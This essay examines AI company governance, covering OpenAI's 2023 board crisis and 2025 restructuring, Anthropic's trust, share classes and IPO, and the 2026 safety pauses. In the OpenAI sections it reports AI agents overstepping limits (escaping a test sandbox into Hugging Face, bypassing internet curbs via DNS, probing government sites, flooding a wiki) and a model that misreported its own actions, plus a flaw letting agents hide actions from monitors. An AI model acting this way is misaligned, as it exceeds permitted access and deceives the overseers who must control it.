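The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had far more support. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter launched with 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They included Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders. They asked the American government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open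 Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this was a request to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one.

By the time he wrote, 1,224 people had signed. That is about 6% of the 20,900 research and engineering staff Zeki counted a month later. The comparison is rough because Zeki's ten companies are not the same group as the signatories' employers, its count may be too low, and some signatories may have had other kinds of job. In the sorting example, 30% of researchers were prosocial. If only the signatories were prosocial, a constrained firm would have trouble finding enough prosocial researchers.

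But a signature is a poor measure of how much someone would sacrifice. Many people who share a concern never sign letters, and those who signed this one risked little because some of their bosses had signed it too. A low number of signatures also doesn't necessarily mean that staff are unwilling to act together. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter when the company's future seemed to depend on it.

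The list also complicates the theory of superstakeholders, which predicts that people with large shareholdings will resist restraint. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, yet he and two of them signed the letter. One explanation is that a slowdown binding everyone would hurt their company much less than slowing down alone, since its rivals could not overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry's leaders as agreeing that no single developer can risk slowing down alone. On that view, even people who control a company and want restraint will ask for public rules instead of relying on the company's own governance. A sceptic could reply that supporting a future international agreement is an easy way to look responsible, and the letter is consistent with both explanations.

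Employees usually give up more by resigning than by signing an open letter. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, left in 2024. VentureBeat reports that their departures increased concern about the company's safety policies. By October 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing elite researchers as leading a revolt within their own companies.

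The most consequential departure over safety was in 2021, when a group of OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic. It showed that people with scarce skills would leave an employer they thought careless, and that investors would fund them. It also added a competitor to the race, which usually increases the danger under the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues' model. Leaving did not turn out to be a financial sacrifice for the founders. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (Korea Times, 2026) values the seven founders' stakes at nearly $150 billion. Other people who resign over safety may lose unvested shares and start nothing, so the founders' wealth is weak evidence of what such a decision normally costs.

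### Two record share sales

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and the owner of the leading AI developer xAI, first sold shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic, another leading developer, followed in November. The sources are *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* and Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026).

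| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Raised at first count | about $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Price per share | $135 | $83 |
| Value of the company at that price | $1.77 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| Rise in the share price on the first day | 19% | 17% |

The Korea Times adds that Anthropic's total could reach $93.5 billion if the banks handling the sale used their option to buy more shares. The company also sold $26 billion of shares privately. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold more than 23 million of the shares in the public offering. At $83 a share, about $1.9 billion of the $81.3 billion went to them rather than to the company.

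Anthropic's sale refutes the strongest version of the argument about capital, which is that investors will not fund a developer with unusual governance at the scale frontier AI development requires. It also removes a limit that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* emphasized, because a listed company can sell shares to the general public.

The share price alone cannot show whether the buyers valued the constraint, because it combines what investors expect a company to earn with the return they demand. Suppose investors expect a company to pay out $100 billion a year for ever. If they demand a return of 10%, it is worth $1 trillion. If they like its mission enough to accept 8%, it is worth $1.25 trillion. But investors who care nothing for the mission and demand 10% would also pay $1.25 trillion if they expected payouts of $125 billion a year.

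Most analysts quoted at the time sounded optimistic. One told WGCU that he had never seen a company grow so fast and become so dominant. Another suggested in The Korea Times that some buyers simply did not want to miss a rare opportunity. The private sale attracted Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies, several of which supply chips or computing power to AI developers. Those suppliers can profit from Anthropic's spending as well as from its shares, so they had commercial reasons to invest whatever they thought of its governance.

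Investors may also have doubted that the constraint would cost them much. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. An investor who thinks a constraint will never reduce profits expects to give up no profit by investing in a company bound by it.

The sale of SpaceX shares is equally hard to interpret as support for a less constrained AI developer. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, so many buyers may have had little interest in xAI. CNBC reported in August 2025, from Nevada state records, that xAI had started as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC, and had given up that status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. The change came two years before the public could buy SpaceX shares, so those buyers did not cause it. Private backers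 might have wanted it, but the date alone is not enough to tell. Since PBC law leaves directors so much freedom, giving up the status may have had little effect on xAI's behavior.

Anthropic's listing makes a better test possible. If the company cancels or delays a profitable product for safety reasons, outsiders can compare the fall in its market value with an estimate of the lost profit. A fall much smaller than the loss would suggest that some investors value restraint or expect caution to raise profits later. A fall larger than the loss would suggest that investors fear more such decisions. The test works only if investors believe the company really gave up profit.

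## OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI has already delayed some products and withheld another for safety reasons, so its record provides evidence not yet available from Anthropic's share price. OpenAI's record also includes the best-known case of an AI developer's staff overruling its board.

### From donations to Microsoft's money

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its directors held all the formal power but could spend only what donors gave them. Musk gave $38 million. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers later claimed he urged the others to set up a for-profit business to compete with Google, tried to gain control of it and left when he failed. *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that in early 2018 he proposed either taking a majority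 stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused.

The founders considered many ways to pay for computing power, including a cryptocurrency, before they settled in 2019 on a "capped-profit" subsidiary under the nonprofit board's control. Profit above a fixed multiple of each investment would go to the nonprofit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the highest multiple as 100, so an early investor's $10 million could have grown to $1 billion before the cap applied. OpenAI informed investors of the nonprofit mission in their contracts and advised them on its website to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors would also get nothing from licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

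Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and committed another $10 billion after the success of ChatGPT. It received no seat on the nonprofit's board, but OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's servers. The news site Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that much of the money would come as computing time rather than cash. The directors had the legal right to run the company, but they depended on Microsoft and the staff to keep it operating.

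### Five days in November 2023

Six people sat on the nonprofit's board: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). No investor or employee could vote them out. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive or remove a fellow director.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive, took away his board seat and removed Brockman as chairman. Their public statement gave little explanation beyond the charge that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

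On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the board had dismissed Altman over a breakdown in communication with him, not over misconduct, finances or safety practices. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

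On Sunday, Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom they had made interim chief executive on Friday. Late on Sunday night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

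On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter demanding that the whole board reinstate both men and resign. The signatories warned that they might otherwise join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. By the evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

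Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board consisting of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. In concessions to the departing directors, Altman accepted an investigation into the affair and returned without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024. The old board had kept its legal power throughout and could have stayed in office, but hardly any employees would have remained.

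### Why the staff sided with Altman

The share sale gave employees a strong financial reason to want Altman back. Shares worth $1 million in early 2023 would have fetched nearly $3 million if the sale went ahead. The company would have been worth far less without its leaders and most of its researchers.

But employees also had little reason to think the board was defending the mission, because the directors had not explained how. A much fuller account emerged two years later, in October 2025, when Sutskever testified for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Murati. He also testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal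 either way.

Toner had given other examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had more than once given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The last complaint directly concerns the company's mission. If the board had made it publicly on the Friday, with evidence, the staff might have split.

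According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale, the law firm that carried out the agreed investigation, found instead that the old board had lost trust in Altman but had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI released only the summary, and the directors who commissioned the investigation held their seats under the settlement that brought Altman back.

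Loyalty and pressure from colleagues probably added signatures. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that many employees did not want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressured to sign, so the count probably overstates how many would have left. Others may have signed for the sake of the mission. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and Sutskever attributed a similar remark to Toner. An employee who thought OpenAI more careful than its rivals had good reason to object to letting it be destroyed.

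The episode is therefore strong evidence that staff and a supplier can together defeat a board that holds every formal power. It is much weaker evidence that they would defeat a board trying to stop a dangerous product, because the directors never asked them to back such a decision. The superstakeholder theory predicts that the board would lose in both cases, but the events of November 2023 tested only the first.

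### The restructuring of 2025

Investors then put further pressure on OpenAI. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not change its structure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a much larger funding round in 2025, could cut its commitment if OpenAI had not made the change by the end of that year.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, leaving the nonprofit with shares and charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where the nonprofit has its headquarters, could have sued to stop the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI had never moved so far towards its original structure in response to an employee revolt or shareholder vote.

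The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. By OpenAI's figures, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The restructuring also removed the profit caps. The Foundation gave up its claim on profits above the caps in return for its shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

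The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, so the other owners' 74% of the shares does not entitle them to choose a single one. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set out further conditions in a statement that she would not object to the restructuring:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
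- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can order precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board.
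- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a similar agreement and also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state.

The first condition goes further than the balancing that PBC law requires. The committee's power was less new. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that it could already delay a launch until the company had dealt with a safety concern. Its members then were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs it. Kolter has described its remit broadly, and UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, gives examples ranging from weapons of mass destruction to the effect of chatbots on users' mental health.

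The overlap between the boards weakens these arrangements. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so almost all the people with the power to dismiss the company's directors were those directors themselves. Three of the committee's four members also sat on both boards. The requirement for a second separate director helps only slightly, and no one is obliged to use the power to halt a release.

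### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" and accusing Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove both men, reverse the restructuring and make OpenAI pay its nonprofit arm more than $130 billion.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (profit that someone has no right to keep). The cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. Musk said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, but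 the jury found that as early as 2021 he knew of the conduct he complained about.

The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the profit-making business, which had created around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. That figure is plausible, since 26% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is about $220 billion, before allowing for any shares issued since the restructuring. The nonprofit's gain counts against the accusation of theft, but a charity can grow rich while losing influence over the business it is supposed to supervise.

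Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. International Business Times Australia later described an appeal to the same court in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for anyone trying to enforce a company's mission. Companies usually drift from their missions in small steps, so a supporter who sues after the first step has little evidence, while one who waits for proof may lose the right to sue. Musk was also at a disadvantage because he owned a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers called his suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage" OpenAI.

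### Two pauses in training

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then let work resume case by case. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed this pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

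A second reason for caution was Astra, a forthcoming model. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

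OpenAI's own policy may have required the pause. In late July, Fortune reported experts' view that the models in the Hugging Face incident might already have crossed a threshold at which the policy required a temporary halt to their development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). OpenAI announced its pause more than three weeks after that criticism, although it said the first restrictions came earlier. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Altman similarly told TIME that the most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not always act as intended, and were advancing faster than the company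 had expected.

Officials were watching but do not appear to have ordered OpenAI to delay Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The prospect of legislation may still have made a voluntary pause more attractive. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to be able to shut down their models, according to the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

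OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident. But neither of the company's long accounts of the pause and Astra's delay mentions the committee. Both accounts present the pause and the delay as management decisions based on the incident and the company's own tests.

Two weeks is about 4% of a year, though OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring may be the larger sacrifice, because it continues after training resumes and, according to OpenAI, uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

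The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case for the training had assumed such access was impossible. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

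The incident also showed how a rule can fail without anyone choosing profit over safety. In August OpenAI had said that it expected staff to pause any activity that set off a highest-priority alert if they could not dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. In September the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. The run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

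Publicity may have influenced the timing of this pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report, notes that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites during the summer. In one case they found digital keys to data at the Department of Education. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, also connects the two events. OpenAI itself attributed the pause to the September incident. These explanations could both be true, because a company that has just admitted one failure of control would find it harder to continue training after another.

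OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after its report of 25 September, and disclosed this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

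### The release that OpenAI shelved

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company's safety team found the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* also attributes the decision to problems researchers flagged in testing. Neither article credits the Safety and Security Committee, so the best-supported explanation is that safety staff supplied the evidence and managers acted on it.

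Under the test of expense, this counts for more than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a planned product in a year when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But paying customers would have noticed these faults, and a business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts does not want one that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime.

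OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is more informative about its concern for outsiders, though the evidence is mixed. OpenAI judged the model capable of severe harm but released it after deciding that its own safeguards were sufficient. It also initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, and accepted that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Those restrictions cost OpenAI some business for the benefit of people who might otherwise have been hacked.

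On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back. As December approached, though, training had been running again for about seven weeks.

### Who can raise the alarm

All these decisions depended on people inside OpenAI who looked for problems and managers who listened to them. Several events in 2026 raise doubts about whether that will last. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks (described in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team still exists.

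In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about new model designs that could speed up progress but make AI systems harder to understand or control. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, it lost three people who had been arguing for restraint. Although the attorneys general's conditions do not depend on such people, they work much better with them.

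Outsiders have sometimes filled the gap. In early September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Given the timing, publicity probably prompted both. OpenAI went further on 28 September, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues.

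The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to block independent scrutiny. The company said it already worked with outside safety organizations and would soon announce more collaborations. It had let METR and Redwood staff work inside the company for their review, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

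## Anthropic's trust, founder control and share sale

While OpenAI's staff were defeating its board in November 2023, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at his company. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The two companies had given different powers to the bodies that guard their missions. OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive itself, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only chooses directors, who oversee the company. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson confirmed that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee.

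Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could still imagine a similar crisis there. The trust could not dismiss a chief executive itself, but a board with a majority of directors chosen by the trust could. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it adopted a structure that makes such a dismissal harder.

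### The trust before the offering

Anthropic says on its website that it created the trust because being a public benefit corporation does not by itself make directors directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the company's solution, a special class of shares for the trust. The five trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

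In late 2023 the trust elected one of five directors. By October 2026 it had the right to elect four of seven. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held each seat. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Loops inferred by elimination that it had also chosen Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

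The trust's fourth seat had been empty since a director resigned in May. For about five months, the board was split evenly between the trust's three directors and three others, and under the charter Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties. The charter did not prevent the trust from filling the seat, so the delay suggests that the trustees saw no urgent need for a majority. That is reassuring if they trusted the founders, but worrying if they had not thought about it.

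The trust also had some influence beyond elections. According to loops, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust could block important decisions under rules Anthropic had not disclosed.

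### Five classes of shares

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's statement. The first draft gave the founders no special votes, but a later one added a single share for them that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

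The table is based mainly on the version of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) that the company filed publicly on 26 October. All the classes are common stock, but only two give their holders a claim on the company's profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
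| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing the "Class T directors", a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the founders organized (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class N stock keeps some of the richest investors from voting in elections. Mowshowitz lists Google and Amazon among its holders, and The Tech Portal values their stakes at more than $100 billion each at the offering price. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, who can then vote. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit, which also gets Class N shares.

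Founder LLC's seven members decide by majority, so any four of them control the Class F vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. SpaceX's offering, by contrast, concentrated power in Musk. If Anthropic's founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ordinary votes would then decide the matter, including those Amodei casts with two charities' shares under irrevocable proxies.

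This structure deals with Hart and Zingales's takeover problem. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that issuing more shares would not dilute the founders' voting power either. But the structure protects the mission only while at least four founders want to protect it.

### Who chooses the seven directors

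Formally, the trust still elects a majority of the board, but one of its seats comes with a condition, according to an Associated Press article on the Boston 25 News website.

| Seats | Who chooses the directors | Whose consent is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | Nobody's |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | Nobody's |
| 1 | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee, both to appoint and to remove |

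The founders are likely to control the nominating committee. The trust's three directors would normally need the seventh director's vote to dismiss Amodei or to stop a release that the founders' three directors supported. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust could not replace that director without the committee's consent.

An empty seventh seat might also favour the founders. The board would again split three to three, and if Anthropic kept its old tie-breaking rule, Amodei would decide. The founders could then get their way by rejecting every candidate for the seat, although the trustees would notice and could protest.

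The condition also limits the founders, who cannot give themselves a fourth director unless the trust nominates one. Each side therefore needs someone the other has accepted. A moderate seventh director would be hard for either side to remove and could be the most independent person on the board. Anthropic's trustees are also outsiders, so they are more clearly separate from the company than the overlapping board of OpenAI's Foundation was.

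The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board helped the founders get onto the nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires a listed company to have an independent committee choose directors, but it exempts any "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. The trust's power was meant to make the board more independent of insiders, but it allowed an insider to help decide who fills the most important seat.

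Before the offering, the charter placed no such condition on the trust's fourth seat, though an unpublished voting agreement may have. The founders' new share took general voting power from ordinary shareholders, and the condition on the seventh seat, if new, took power from the trust.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's power to choose directors is of little use if someone can abolish the trust. Before the offering, the charter allowed the trust's shares to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trust agreed and several classes of shareholders approved by large majorities. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

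According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, partly because a supermajority of its investors could terminate the arrangement, a power Fortune calls a "kill switch". This power is an advantage for anyone who worries that a guardian might do too much, but for the purposes of the Harvard Law Review chapter it is a weakness, because it lets the people with the most money at stake end the constraint. Even so, a supermajority would have been difficult to assemble if the founders and staff objected.

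Anthropic made the trust agreement and the founders' agreement public as exhibits to its registration statement. On the statement's cover, the company says only that Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz, who went through the filing section by section, reports that these matters include overruling the trust, which the founders and employees can do together. He also reports that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity.

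If his account is right, the trust now depends less on investors and more on staff. This rule may concede less to staff than it appears to, since OpenAI's staff had no votes in 2023 and still overruled a board by threatening to leave together. A trust that faced united founders and employees would probably lose, whatever powers its documents gave it. With a vote, employees can prevail without threatening to destroy the company, and trustees can learn how much support they have before a crisis.

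### Giving votes to people who give shares away

Weighting votes by charitable pledges is a clever response to the superstakeholder problem, because an employee who has pledged her shares to charity will not get rich from them.

The company in the earlier example can gain $10 million by doing $50 million of harm. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, an employee who cares a hundredth as much about other people's losses as about her own will vote for the harmful plan if she owns more than about 4% of the company. If she owns 5% but has pledged to give it all away, she loses nothing herself by voting against the plan, so even a slight concern for others is enough to make her oppose it.

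That result assumes that she values a dollar for her charity no more than a dollar for anyone else. The harmful plan would bring her charity $500,000. If she thought each of those dollars would do more than about $81 of good, she would vote for the plan because she would expect the donation to outweigh the damage. Some donors do think that the best charities achieve far more per dollar than ordinary spending. A person who has pledged her wealth to a cause may therefore want the share price to rise as much as someone who plans to spend the money on herself. Most employees have also presumably pledged only part of their shares.

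Pledges affect who votes as well as voters' incentives. People who promise to give away a large part of their wealth are probably more prosocial than average, so the rule gives more votes to the employees a constrained firm most needs. But it may still favor people with the wrong beliefs, since a very generous employee can think that fears about AI are exaggerated.

Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, according to Rijo, so they can no longer vote to weaken the trust. But losing a vote will not keep anyone at the company who wants to leave, and staff are becoming freer to do so. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders and other large holders up to a year.

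Once staff can sell, some will be rich enough to resign on principle, while others will have less reason to refuse a job offer from Meta. Those who sell most of their shares stop being superstakeholders in the chapter's sense, though they may remain hard to replace. Class E therefore reduces the effect of large shareholdings on how staff vote. But the company still depends on public-spirited employees, and Class E makes that dependence part of its constitution.

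### The promise to pause

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its share classes, because several of its commitments have already become expensive to keep. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy's history, quotes the policy's statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities got ahead of safeguards. According to the essay, a longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound so that he could hear the sirens safely.

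In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the rewritten policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise had become much more expensive to keep. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, so a pause in 2023 would have put a tiny fraction of its later value at risk.

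Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. If it stops while others continue, a less careful developer may release the same dangerous systems, and Anthropic will have lost its influence over how the industry builds them. But Armstrong and colleagues' race model implies that a developer with only a small lead can reduce the risk of disaster by binding itself to full safety, even though it then loses the race. On those assumptions, Anthropic dropped its promise for the situation in which keeping it would have done the most good.

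Anthropic could reply that a reckless or badly informed rival might cut its precautions far more than the model assumes. Whichever argument is better, the episode fails the test of expense, because the company rewrote the rule before the rule had forced it to stop. The trust also did little to protect the policy. The trustees either accepted the change or did not stop it, so the company was able to change a promise that employees had compared to being tied to a mast.

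### The dispute with the Pentagon

On 24 February, the day Anthropic published the new policy, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei until that Friday to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Hegseth threatened that if Amodei refused, he would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private production, or declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would in effect put it on a government blacklist. Anthropic would not drop its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

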